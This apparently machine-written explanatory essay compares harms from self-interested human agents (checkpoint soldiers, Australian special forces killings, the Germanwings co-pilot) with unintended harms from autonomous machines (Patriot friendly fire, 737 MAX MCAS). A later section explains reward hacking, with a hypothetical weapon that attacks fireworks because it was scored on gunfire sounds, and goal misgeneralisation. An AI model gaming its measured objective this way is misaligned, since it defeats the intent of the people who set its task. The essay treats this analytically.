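# Human agents with their own intentions and autonomous machines: comparing the risks in high-stakes decisions

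## What is being compared

Governments, companies and courts often delegate high-stakes decisions, such as those made by a guard at a roadblock or a pilot landing a plane. Until recently the decision-makers were people, who brought their own hopes, grudges and fears to the work. Machines can now make some of the same decisions. They have no such motives, but they can misidentify what is in front of them, follow a badly written instruction literally, or carry out a criminal order without hesitating. For about twenty years, philosophers, lawyers, engineers and soldiers have argued over whether people or machines are safer to trust. Most of the argument has been about weapons, but the same question arises with aircraft, cars and courtrooms.

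### A car at a checkpoint

One example is a wartime military checkpoint on a road outside a town at dusk. A car approaches faster than most and does not slow at the warning sign. It may hold a bomb, or a family whose driver has missed the sign or whose brakes are bad. The person or machine controlling the gun has a few seconds to fire or hold fire.

Oppel (2010) reported in *Tighter Rules Fail to Stem Deaths of Innocent Afghans at Checkpoints* that American and NATO troops in Afghanistan, firing from convoys and checkpoints, had killed 30 people and wounded 80 in less than a year, and that none of the victims turned out to be a danger. General Stanley McChrystal, then the commander there, told his troops, "We have shot an amazing number of people." In the fuller version of his remarks in Talking Points Memo's *Gen. McChrystal*, he spoke of young soldiers who must make "very rapid decisions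 in often very unclear situations", and of cars that had families in them.

These figures leave out the cars that soldiers let through, so they don't give an error rate. They do show that the shootings were hard to reduce. McChrystal had issued new rules to protect civilians, and by United Nations counts, civilian deaths from air attacks fell by more than a third in 2009. Deaths from convoy and checkpoint shootings fell only from 41 to 36. One plausible explanation is that rules written at headquarters have more influence on strikes that officers plan in advance than on decisions soldiers make in three seconds.

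An armed soldier at a checkpoint can make a bad decision for many reasons. He may shoot because he is terrified, or because a friend died at the same spot last week. He may be so exhausted that he mistakes a waving arm for a weapon. He may take money to let a car through without searching it, or recognise the driver and settle an old quarrel. He may obey an officer's order to shoot at every car after dark. He may also hold fire out of pity when the car is carrying a bomb.

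He could be replaced by a gun with a camera, a radar and a program that fires when a vehicle meets certain conditions. Those conditions may be badly chosen. If the program treats any car going faster than 60 kilometres an hour inside a marked line as an attack, the gun will fire on the driver with bad brakes. The program may also misidentify a roof rack as a gun barrel. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, also lists hacking, bias and software bugs as risks. If an officer orders the gun to shoot at every car after dark, it will do so. If the army has installed the same program at two hundred checkpoints, any flaw in it will be present at all of them.

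### Principals, agents and own aims

The soldier and the gun both act for an army, which in turn acts for a state. Lawyers and economists use the term *principal* for the person or body on whose behalf someone makes a decision. A *human agent* is a person who decides or acts for a principal and also has aims of their own.

The law also requires agreement. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes the standard American definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law, under which the agent acts on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control, and both agree to this. Software does not agree to anything, whereas even a conscript, who may have barely agreed to serve, can withdraw that agreement and put down the rifle.

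An agent's *own aims* are the goals it pursues for itself rather than because the principal set them. The soldier at the checkpoint wants to get home alive, earn a promotion, and perhaps get even. He also doesn't want to be a man who killed a child. So an agent's own aims can lead it to depart from the principal's wishes in good ways as well as bad.

Economists call the losses that come from an agent's differing incentives "agency costs", and the law has long assumed that they exist. A comment in the Restatement, which *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes, explains why a principal's control is always incomplete: "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands." An automaton can now do the agent's job, and it may well be mindless, but it also executes commands imperfectly.

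Adam Elkus, a defence columnist, argued in War on the Rocks' *Secret Agent Man* that a rifleman and a computer program can fairly be considered together. A commander considering a machine, he wrote, should ask what he already asks before sending out frightened teenagers with rifles: can we trust these agents to do the job with acceptable military and ethical consequences? *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) takes a more cautious approach. It treats AI agents as fundamentally software, and takes from the law of human agents only a list of harms to avoid. The two positions are broadly compatible, because one can ask the same question about both agents without supposing that they are the same sort of thing.

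An *autonomous machine* is a system that, once given a task, selects and carries out actions without further human approval. An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A *failure mode* is a distinct way in which an agent comes to cause harm. Revenge and a badly written target description are different failure modes, even if the same family dies, because they need entirely different remedies. A *high-stakes decision* is one where a mistake deprives someone of life, liberty or something comparably important, and can't be fully undone. At the checkpoint, firing and holding fire can both be fatal mistakes.

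### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "autonomous", which engineers use for a machine that acts without anyone approving each step. In a footnote to *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin defines autonomy as the ability to pick out and attack a target after someone has given the machine that task, not as free will or moral agency, the philosopher's meaning. This kind of autonomy comes in degrees. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence at all.

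Philosophers use "autonomy" in a much more demanding sense. Kant understood it as self-legislation, in which a moral agent lays down the principles of its own conduct. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes weakly autonomous systems, which choose the means to a goal that somebody else has supplied, from strongly autonomous ones, which can set their own goals and revise the standards by which they judge them. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) ties this stronger sense to blame. On his account, autonomous agents' actions originate in them and reflect their ends, so nobody else can be held responsible for what they do.

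The common definition of an autonomous weapon, which the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross broadly share, is wide enough to cover landmines, as Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A landmine "selects" its target with a pressure plate, though nobody thinks it has a will. Lundgren and Wood find that, taken literally, the definition also covers combat dogs and individual human soldiers, who can likewise select and engage targets without asking anyone. The two guards at the checkpoint both fire without further approval, so the engineer's sense of autonomy doesn't capture the difference between them, which is whether the guard wants anything.

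People who switch between the two meanings make several kinds of mistakes. In 2017, for example, the UK Ministry of Defence defined autonomous systems as those "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said in the same document that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. Under such a demanding definition, a ministry can own a gun that picks its own targets and truthfully deny owning an autonomous weapon. Lundgren and Wood think the definition looks designed to allow this denial. Later British doctrine softened the definition.

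A machine can be autonomous in the engineer's sense without being responsible for what it does. A sentry gun chooses its targets only in that sense, so its choice does not by itself shift the blame from the officer to the gun. Sparrow kept the two ideas apart. He held that fire-and-forget missiles raise no ethical question beyond those of other long-range weapons, and he aimed his argument at future machines that would form and revise something like their own beliefs and values. His conclusion therefore does not apply to a gun with a speed threshold.

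A machine without a will can still be out of control, because its program can surprise everyone who built it. War on the Rocks noted that a simple loop that fires regardless of what is happening around it would be as bad as an algorithm too complex to follow.

Some philosophers would rather we stop calling machines autonomous. According to *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they object that the word blurs the line between autonomy and mere automaticity. They have a point, but the engineers' sense has prevailed. American policy uses it, and a United Nations expert group agreed on similar wording for lethal autonomous weapons in 2026. The terms "autonomous machine" and "autonomous weapon" carry only that sense.

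### Three sources of human harm

People kill civilians in war for many reasons. Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* reproduces a list of them from Slim's book *Killing Civilians*, including genocide, looting, revenge and accident. For a comparison with machines, the human agent's own contribution falls into three kinds.

One is deliberate wrongdoing for private ends: the soldier who shoots the driver to rob him. Another is passion, such as fear or a wish for revenge. The last is honest error, where a soldier who wants only to do his duty mistakes a family for an attack. (Slim's list also includes killing that "furthers the war strategically". That purpose belongs to the principal, and a soldier or a machine can serve it equally well.)

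Two questions help to classify a shooting. Would the soldier have fired had he known who was in the car? Would a calm stranger with the same training and the same view of the road have fired? The robber and the avenger would have fired even if they had known. A soldier who made an honest error would not have, but the calm stranger would have made the same mistake. A frightened soldier is harder to classify. He would have held fire had he known, which makes his shot look like an error, but the stranger would have waited a second longer, so the soldier's wish to survive partly caused the shot. Real shootings will often combine error with the wish to survive, because fear changes what people think they see.

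Private gain and passion involve the agent's own motives, unlike honest error, but arguments for machines tend to count all three together. *Warfare* quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who combined a point about motive with one about memory when he said of military robots in 2005, "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, a survey of the debate, Horowitz (2016) gives "rage, revenge, and errors from fatigue" as reasons why soldiers kill unnecessarily. Arkin does the same at greater length, listing freedom from anger and from the need for self-protection alongside better sensors and faster handling of information.

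All of these may be real advantages, but they rest on different evidence. A machine without greed or fear removes those motives by design. It removes honest error only if it identifies threats more accurately than the soldier did, which has to be tested in the dark, in the rain, and with drivers who behave strangely. If most of the Afghan checkpoint deaths were honest errors, an autonomous gun with mediocre sensors would have killed mostly the same people. McChrystal's account suggests fear and confusion far more than malice, but it can't establish the proportions, and as a general speaking to his own troops, he had reason to describe their actions kindly.

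### How the dispute developed

Many navies have long had close-in guns with an automatic mode in which the gun finds its own targets. An operator can switch this mode on when more missiles arrive than a person can track. Horowitz notes that countries used such guns for decades without opposition.

The argument took shape in the 2000s, while the US Army was planning what the media described as a robot army. Sparrow asked in 2007 who could answer for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon, and concluded that nobody fairly could. Later writers call this problem the responsibility gap. Arkin had proposed a project on ethical control of lethal robots to the US Army Research Office in 2006, and received $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM. He planned to survey soldiers, roboticists and policy makers in the first year, design a system in the second and test a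 prototype in the third. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Abney and Bekey, 2008) was an early report on the risks and ethics of such machines. Arkin's 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, argued that robots could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do. Sparrow and Arkin could both be right, because a weapon could kill fewer civilians than soldiers would and still leave nobody to blame for the ones it killed.

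On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, its case against killer robots, and two days later the Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in weapons. The next spring Christof Heyns, a United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, recommended a moratorium. Arkin, who opposed an immediate ban, supported the recommendation. Diplomats then began talks in Geneva under a treaty on inhumane conventional weapons. After more than a decade of these talks, states agreed in November 2026 to spend two more years drafting an instrument, but without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch had asked for treaty negotiations within one year.

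Lawyers have carried the dispute beyond the battlefield to AI agents, which are programs that carry out computer tasks for whoever uses them. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, asked how courts should treat harm from something that does not intend anything in the way people do. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, were more worried about agents competent enough to do what would be a crime if a person did it, and proposed that designers build them to obey the law. By 2026 the question of machine intention had reached litigation, including wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, used experiments with AI agents to develop a test for when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. The test does not require first deciding whether the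 system is a person, and they applied it to recent lawsuits of this kind.

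## How a human agent's own aims lead to harm

Nobody doubts that people have intentions, while courts are only starting to ask what an AI program intends. But an employer or a commander can't see a person's intentions, so a guard who has taken a bribe can look like any other guard.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when an agent has his own aims and knows things the principal doesn't, and the principal can't watch everything he does. Before an army posts a guard, it can't fully know whether he is brave, honest, ill or in debt, so it tests and examines him. Once he is at the checkpoint, it can't fully know what he does there, so it relies on supervisors, written reports and sometimes cameras. These gaps in the army's knowledge would matter much less if he wanted exactly what it wanted.

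A short condition describes when a calculating agent will betray the principal:

b > q·s + m

Here b is the agent's private gain, q is the chance of detection as he judges it, and s is the penalty if someone catches him. Multiplying q by s gives the penalty he can expect on average. The last term, m, is the guilt he feels whether or not anyone finds out.

Suppose a smuggler offers a guard $2,000 to wave a truck through without a search. (The numbers are invented.) The guard thinks he has a 5% chance of getting caught, and he would pay $30,000 to avoid prison and the loss of his career, so his expected penalty is $1,500. He would also pay $1,000 not to feel like a crook. He refuses, because the total of $2,500 is more than the bribe. Then the army, short of people, takes the second guard off the night shift. The chance of getting caught falls to 2%, and the expected penalty to $600. His total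 cost is now $1,600, so he takes the money, although his character hasn't changed.

Most safeguards act on one of the four terms. Moving guards between posts without notice lowers b, because the smuggler no longer knows whom to pay. Cameras raise q, and courts set s. Training and upbringing raise m, and conscience and the fear of punishment are enough to deter most people. One weakness of the condition is that it treats q as outside the agent's control, when an agent who knows the system well can often lower it.

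### Firing early to stay alive

The condition fits bribery better than fear. A soldier watching a car come towards him weighs the risk of shooting a harmless driver against the risk of being killed by an attacker, not the effect on his career.

Let L be how much the soldier minds wrongly holding fire and C how much he minds wrongly firing. He does better by firing once the chance that a car is carrying a bomb exceeds C/(C + L). If he minds both mistakes equally, that threshold is 50%. If he minds his own death ten times as much as a stranger's, it drops to about 9%, and about ten in eleven cars just above it will be harmless. This can happen even if he is neither cruel nor careless. His commander, who is trying to keep the local population's support and isn't standing in the road, would probably choose a higher threshold.

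When a soldier at a checkpoint faces an ambiguous threat at close range, the prospect of punishment fails to stop him from shooting because he fears a bomb more than a court-martial. Wrongful shootings are also hard to detect, because rules of engagement generally allow self-defence and only the soldier knows what he saw and how frightened he was. An investigator who arrives an hour later has only a wrecked car and the soldier's account. This may help to explain why McChrystal's stricter rules did so little to reduce deaths at Afghan checkpoints. Concrete barriers and a longer approach road seem more promising, since they let the soldier wait without risking his life.

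### Revenge, and the comrades who might report it

Revenge usually follows a loss. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official said that troops in Iraq had seen friends killed and injured, and that anger was a normal reaction. The release accompanied *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), still one of the few surveys to ask soldiers in a war zone how they treat civilians. It was the fourth mental health survey of the Iraq war and, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*, the first to cover battlefield ethics.

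Army medical experts questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between 28 August and 3 October 2006. About 10%, or roughly 180 people, said they had mistreated civilians by physical violence or by damaging their property, according to the news story *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (2007). Soldiers who were very angry, had been through heavy combat or showed signs of mental illness were nearly twice as likely to have done so. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reports the same finding more narrowly, saying that soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely to hit or kick a noncombatant.

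Anger probably caused some of the abuse, but a survey taken at one moment can't establish which came first. Heavy combat may also explain part of the link, because it makes soldiers angry and brings them into more houses and more confrontations with civilians.

Other soldiers are the main safeguard against revenge, because a commander is rarely present. Only 40% of the Marines and 55% of the soldiers said they would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Time published these figures in an extract from a subcommittee's report on civilian casualty cases. The report suggested that people may stay silent because they feel the act was justified, fear for their careers, are loyal, or don't know they have a duty to report. The subcommittee recommended a heavier maximum punishment for dereliction of duty. This would raise s in the condition, which has little effect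 while q stays close to zero.

Soldiers in a patrol don't decide independently whether to report a killing. They share a barracks, a sergeant and an idea of what a decent comrade does, so if one keeps quiet the others probably will too. This is a correlated failure, in which the same fault affects many agents at once because they share a design, an order or a culture. If four witnesses each had an independent 55% chance of reporting the killing, the chance that all four would stay silent would be 0.45 to the fourth power, or about 4%. Because their decisions are linked, the real chance is probably higher.

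The troops replied anonymously, according to a press report that the blogger weiwentg copied in *DOD survey shows ethical struggle in war* (2007). Anonymity should have made admissions easier, but a man who had committed a serious crime still had good reason to leave the box blank, so the 10% is more likely to be too low than too high for the people surveyed. The figure can't represent the whole force, because officials told AP that they had chosen the units with the most combat. The category is also very broad, ranging from needlessly breaking a door to beating someone. Troops may also be less willing to report a friend than they said they were.

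The official in the U.S. Army release found the survey reassuring and said that troops who had angry thoughts had not acted on them. That claim is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who admitted mistreating civilians. Arkin draws the opposite conclusion from the survey and uses it in his case for robots.

### Killing for standing

An agent can act for private gains other than money. In 2016 the head of the Australian army heard rumours that special forces had murdered people in Afghanistan and asked the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force (IGADF) to investigate. The Inspector-General appointed Paul Brereton, a judge and army reserve general. After four years, IGADF's *Afghanistan Inquiry Report* (2020) set out credible information that soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents, and that 25 current or former personnel had taken part as principals or accessories.

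"Credible information" is a low standard, which Brereton compared to having reasonable grounds for a supposition. He had no power to find anyone guilty. But he applied the standard carefully, finding no substance in the suspicions about 28 other incidents that he examined in detail and dropping a further 11 early.

Most of the dead were prisoners, and none of the 23 incidents was a hard decision in the heat of battle. The law was also clear to the soldiers, since Brereton met no witness who claimed to have misunderstood it. Better training in the rules or a better view of the victim would therefore have changed little.

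He could not be certain why the patrol commanders, who were corporals and sergeants, had done it. He thought they wanted to rid the battlefield of people they took for insurgents, to "blood" new members of the patrol, and to kill more of the enemy than other patrols did. Competing for kills is a private aim, though it uses the army's measure of success. A commander who shoots a suspected insurgent may even believe he is doing the army's work more thoroughly than the army allows.

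That belief is a common cause of disobedience, because the agent decides he understands the job better than the people who wrote the orders. Supervision by officers is meant to prevent this, but in Afghanistan it failed for reasons that had seemed sensible. The Australian army trusts subordinates to carry out a commander's intent in their own way. Troop commanders watched over the operation from a distance for sound tactical reasons, so they could not see inside the compounds. They were also new to this kind of deployment and worked among veteran sergeants. According to the IGADF report, colleagues ostracised officers who tried to take back control, and superiors often failed to back them.

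The junior soldiers also had aims of their own, which led them to obey. In the practice known as blooding, a patrol commander told a new soldier to shoot a prisoner so that he could achieve his first kill. The new soldier had worked for years to join the regiment, and his patrol commander, whom Brereton described as a "demigod" in the eyes of such soldiers, could advance or ruin his career. Refusing would have put that career at risk, so he obeyed and killed the prisoner. A principal may rely on self-interest to keep people obedient, but they may obey their immediate superior instead of the principal.

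Afterwards the patrols tried to avoid detection. They carried pistols, radios or grenades, known as "throwdowns", and placed them beside a body before photographing it to make the dead man look like a fighter. Brereton thought the practice had probably begun as a way to avoid awkward questions after lawful shootings of people who turned out to be unarmed. Soldiers who already carried throwdowns and knew how to write a false account could then use both to hide a murder.

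The people who should have caught the patrols' lies made lying easier. Staff officers and lawyers edited reports until every shooting appeared to comply with the rules of engagement, often using stock phrases, and patrols learned which phrases would satisfy headquarters. Investigators tended to dismiss Afghan complaints as insurgent propaganda or attempts to get compensation. People on base were reluctant to question men who risked their lives outside it. Most of these officers didn't know they were concealing crimes. The Brereton Report traced many of their failings to trust and loyalty, which an army can't easily do without.

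His strongest practical suggestion was to give special forces official helmet cameras. Some soldiers had already worn their own, and the footage had exposed at least one apparent war crime. A camera can record a crime even if no comrade has the courage to report it, but someone still has to switch it on and someone else has to watch the recording.

The inquiry gathered substantial evidence, but criminal courts have not yet tested most of it. Brereton's team interviewed 423 witnesses, some of whom used their training in resisting interrogation against him. He could compel witnesses to speak only because the law prevented prosecutors from using their answers against them. A later review, which IGADF has summarised, rejected claims that the inquiry had bullied or coerced witnesses.

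Prosecutions have been slow. Oliver Schulz, a former special forces soldier, has pleaded not guilty to a 2012 war crime murder. In April 2026 police arrested Ben Roberts-Smith, Australia's most decorated living veteran, over five deaths. Prosecutors charged him with two counts of war crime murder and three of aiding or abetting war crime murder, according to AP's *Decorated Australian veteran remains behind bars on Afghan war crime charges* (2026). A civil judge ruled in 2023 that he had probably killed four noncombatants unlawfully, but a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, as KIOS's *Australia charges ex‑soldier with 5 war‑crime murders in Afghanistan* (2026) explains. Roberts-Smith denied murdering anyone in an interview covered in The New Daily's *'Never committed a war crime'* (2026).

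### The locked door on Germanwings flight 9525

An insider who plans a betrayal has an advantage over other wrongdoers because the people he works for have already given him access. On 24 March 2015, an Airbus A320 of the German airline Germanwings left Barcelona for Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. BEA's *Final Report* (2016), by the French air accident investigators, gives the sequence of events. The captain left the cockpit at 9:30:24. At 9:30:53, the co-pilot changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest value the system accepts. The aircraft descended smoothly for ten minutes while air traffic controllers called on several frequencies and someone beat on the cockpit door. It hit a mountainside in the French Alps at 9:41:06, killing everyone on board.

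After the attacks of 11 September 2001, aviation authorities required reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. The designers also planned for a pilot collapsing. A crew member outside can enter an emergency code on a keypad, which sounds a buzzer in the cockpit for 15 seconds. If nobody inside responds, the door unlocks for five seconds. If the pilot moves a switch to LOCK instead, the keypad stops working for five minutes, and the pilot can then use the switch again. Pilots needed to be able to refuse entry because a hijacker might force a flight attendant to give up the code. The system therefore always let whoever was in the cockpit keep others out, on the assumption that the threat would come from the cabin.

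The co-pilot seems to have practised the settings on the outbound flight that morning. While the captain was out of the cockpit, he set the target altitude to 100 feet for three seconds, and later kept it there for most of a period of nearly two minutes. He changed it to 25,000 feet two seconds before the captain buzzed to come back in. The aircraft was already descending on controllers' instructions, so its path did not reveal what he had done, and French controllers' screens did not then display the altitude a pilot had selected. The final report says only that this "may be interpreted as a rehearsal for suicide", while BEA's presentation of the report states that he had practised the settings.

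His employer was unaware of what his doctors knew about his condition. He had suffered a severe depression in 2008 and 2009, and his medical certificate would become invalid if the depression returned. From December 2014 he had symptoms, possibly of a psychotic depression. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. Doctors wrote him sick notes, but he did not pass all of them on. The doctors told no authority about his condition, because German law can punish a breach of medical confidentiality with prison. Pilots who flew with him in those months noticed nothing worrying.

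The system relied on a sick pilot to report his own illness but penalised him heavily for doing so. The co-pilot had borrowed about €41,000 for his training. If he became permanently unfit to fly, insurance would have paid him €58,799 once, with nothing to replace his future salary. He would also have lost the career he had wanted since his training began at 20. BEA recommended softening the consequences of losing a licence, which reduces b, the condition's term for the gain from hiding an illness.

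No penalty could have deterred the crash itself. A man who expects to be dead in ten minutes has no reason to fear a court or an employer, so q·s drops out and only m remains. His illness may have weakened m as well. BEA thought he had probably lost some connection with reality, and its investigators do not assign blame. Whatever his responsibility, he was so dangerous because he could still choose a moment, operate the autopilot and keep a door shut.

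### Why a planned act differs from a random fault

Airlines carry two pilots partly because one may fall ill. Under the 1% rule, aviation doctors accept a small risk that a pilot will become incapacitated, because they expect the other pilot to take over. BEA pointed out that this reasoning fails when a pilot means to crash, and proposed a target at least a hundred times stricter, 0.01%, for mental disorders that could lead to such an act. It conceded that the target might be hard to reach. Psychiatrists had told the investigators that nobody can predict the onset of sudden psychosis, and that some patients hide their history or pretend to be well.

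The outbound flight lasted 116 minutes, and the captain was out of the cockpit for about four and a half of them. If the co-pilot had suffered a heart attack at a random moment, there would have been roughly a 4% chance that the captain was out at the time. But a co-pilot who intended harm could wait for the captain to leave, so the captain's presence for the other 96% of the flight gave almost no protection against him.

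The same reasoning undermines the standard engineering method of multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards. If two unrelated safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, both will fail together about once in ten thousand. This calculation doesn't hold when the danger comes from someone who knows the safeguards. He can wait until one is down and then disable the other, or turn an inspection into evidence in his favour, as the patrols did with their throwdowns. Adding more safeguards therefore helps less than the calculation suggests, and some of them may help him, as the cockpit door did.

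Within days of the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. A flight attendant inside could open the door for the captain, and BEA thought that having someone else there might interrupt a suicidal pilot's train of thought. But a second person cannot always stop the pilot. When a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately flew his aircraft into the ground in 1994, the co-pilot was in the cockpit and could not stop him. In 1982, a Japan Airlines captain with schizophrenia pushed the nose down on final approach with both hands while his co-pilot pulled the other way. The rule also puts another person with their own aims within reach of the controls, and BEA observed that a door cannot address a risk that could be present on both sides of it.

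These cases don't show that planned harm kills more people than accidents do. Deliberate crashes are rare, and Brereton stressed that most soldiers in the Australian task group went back to Afghanistan repeatedly without committing war crimes. A principal can also deter an agent who plans harm or talk him out of it, and the agent's preparations may leave traces, as the rehearsal did in the flight data. A worn bearing can't be deterred, but its failure doesn't depend on whether an inspector is present, so an engineer who tests enough bearings can learn how often they fail. A guard who has behaved perfectly for a year under observation may only have been waiting for a shift when no one was watching.

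## How a machine causes harm without wanting to

An autonomous gun at a checkpoint has no motive to kill, such as debt or revenge, and it works the same way whether or not anyone is watching. If it kills a family in a car, the cause is somewhere in the steps between its camera and its trigger.

### From the camera to the trigger

The camera and radar turn the approaching car into measurements: a shape, a distance, a speed. Dust or a low sun can spoil them, and the radar may pick up the lorry behind. In the next step, classification, a program sorts the measurements into a category, such as "civilian car" or "attacking vehicle", and can mistake a roof rack for a gun barrel. The program then applies its goal, the rule for what to do about each category. An officer who wanted to stop bombers may have approved a rule that stops fast cars. Finally, the gun fires, and it may keep firing after the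 driver has braked.

Each step runs as if the previous step's result were correct. A soldier who has decided that a car is hostile can still notice a child at the window and think again, but an autonomous gun will check again only if someone has programmed it to. It may not detect the mistake afterwards either. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, notes that the Patriot, an American air defence system, had no way to detect that it had shot down a friendly aircraft.

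### Goals that leave something out

A misspecified goal is an instruction or training target that differs from what the principal wanted. The army wants the gun to stop attacks, but no sensor measures "attack". The threshold of 60 kilometres an hour is a measurable substitute, and it works only as long as attackers drive faster than that and harmless drivers don't.

Systems that learn from rewards can make this worse. Engineers give the system a score, and it finds by trial and error whatever behaviour raises that score, including behaviour nobody intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) imagine a weapon whose task is to reduce enemy presence, which its designers measure by the sound of gunfire. It attacks building sites and firework displays because they are loud. Colijn and Podar are arguing for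 regulation and report no experiments, so their example illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

A rule that people write by hand can also be too broad, as an RAF crew found over Kuwait.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot's computers classify the objects its radar tracks and, according to MIT Technology Review, show the results to the operators as icons on a screen. The system also sends a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically.

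Early on 23 March 2003, local time, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the criteria in the battery's computer were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, when they should have covered the known threat from Iraq.

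The coded signal should have caught the error, but the Tornado's equipment for answering it had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery could also have used a simpler, unencrypted signal, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its operators knew little about what else was in the sky. They saw an icon for a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

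The operators had followed their rules of engagement. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and according to FlightGlobal they had successfully engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before. Their trust is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The British inquiry found that if the operators had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

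Commanders responded by keeping the launchers on standby, so that someone had to take a second look before a battery could fire. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only that crews prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires. A battery fired, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

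Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot missile system since the late 1970s, was not surprised by its friendly fire problems (*Patriot Wars*, 2017). He had warned against relying on its automatic mode, which engineers had adapted from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is far less to confuse with a target. Early guidance was against using the mode, but the army came to trust it after the 1991 Gulf War. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an army briefing conceded that 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had also eroded the skills operators needed to track aircraft.

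The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found that the Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it protected, and that none of them caused any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. The board concluded that a largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control.

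### Conditions nobody tested

The Patriot's designers had at least thought about friendly aircraft, but other machines fail because they meet something their designers and testers never considered. On the first deployment of American F-22 fighters to the Pacific, the onboard computers on eight of them all failed when the planes crossed the international date line. Everyone knew where the line was, as Scharre points out, but testers had not found out what crossing it would do to the software.

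A program that learns from examples can fail in a less obvious way. Suppose engineers train the checkpoint gun on recordings in which every attacker, and nobody else, happened to be driving alone. The program could get a perfect score by learning to fire at any car with one person in it. Nobody would notice until the gun fired at someone harmless, such as a doctor driving alone to a night call. This is called goal misgeneralisation. The engineers set the right target, but the program learned a different one that gave the same results in training.

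Conditions can also change after the gun is in place. Colijn and Podar give the example of new military uniforms, which a program trained on the old ones may not recognise. At the checkpoint, more drivers may have bad brakes as the war goes on and spare parts run out. The gun's program would not have changed since it passed its tests, but the gun would kill more people by mistake.

### One fault in every aircraft

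Correlated failures among people come from shared orders or a shared culture, while those among machines usually come from shared software, because every copy contains the same faults.

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s had, which made it less stable in some situations. To compensate, the company added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. A single faulty sensor could activate MCAS repeatedly.

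Two airliners with the same software crashed less than five months apart. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began to dive soon after leaving Addis Ababa. The pilots tried to bring the nose up, but the aircraft hit the ground six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

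Boeing's decisions had made the fault harder for pilots to correct. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) records that the company rejected an indicator light for MCAS and that an alert for disagreeing sensors did not work. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports the committee's finding that Boeing also concealed the software's existence from pilots. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists Boeing's assumptions about how pilots unfamiliar with MCAS would react among the company's basic errors. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan.

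The pilots had only minutes to correct the fault, whereas Boeing and the regulators had the 132 days between the crashes, during which airlines kept flying the aircraft. Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes* reports that authorities grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after the second crash. According to Good Morning America, they were still reviewing Boeing's proposed pilot training in September 2020.

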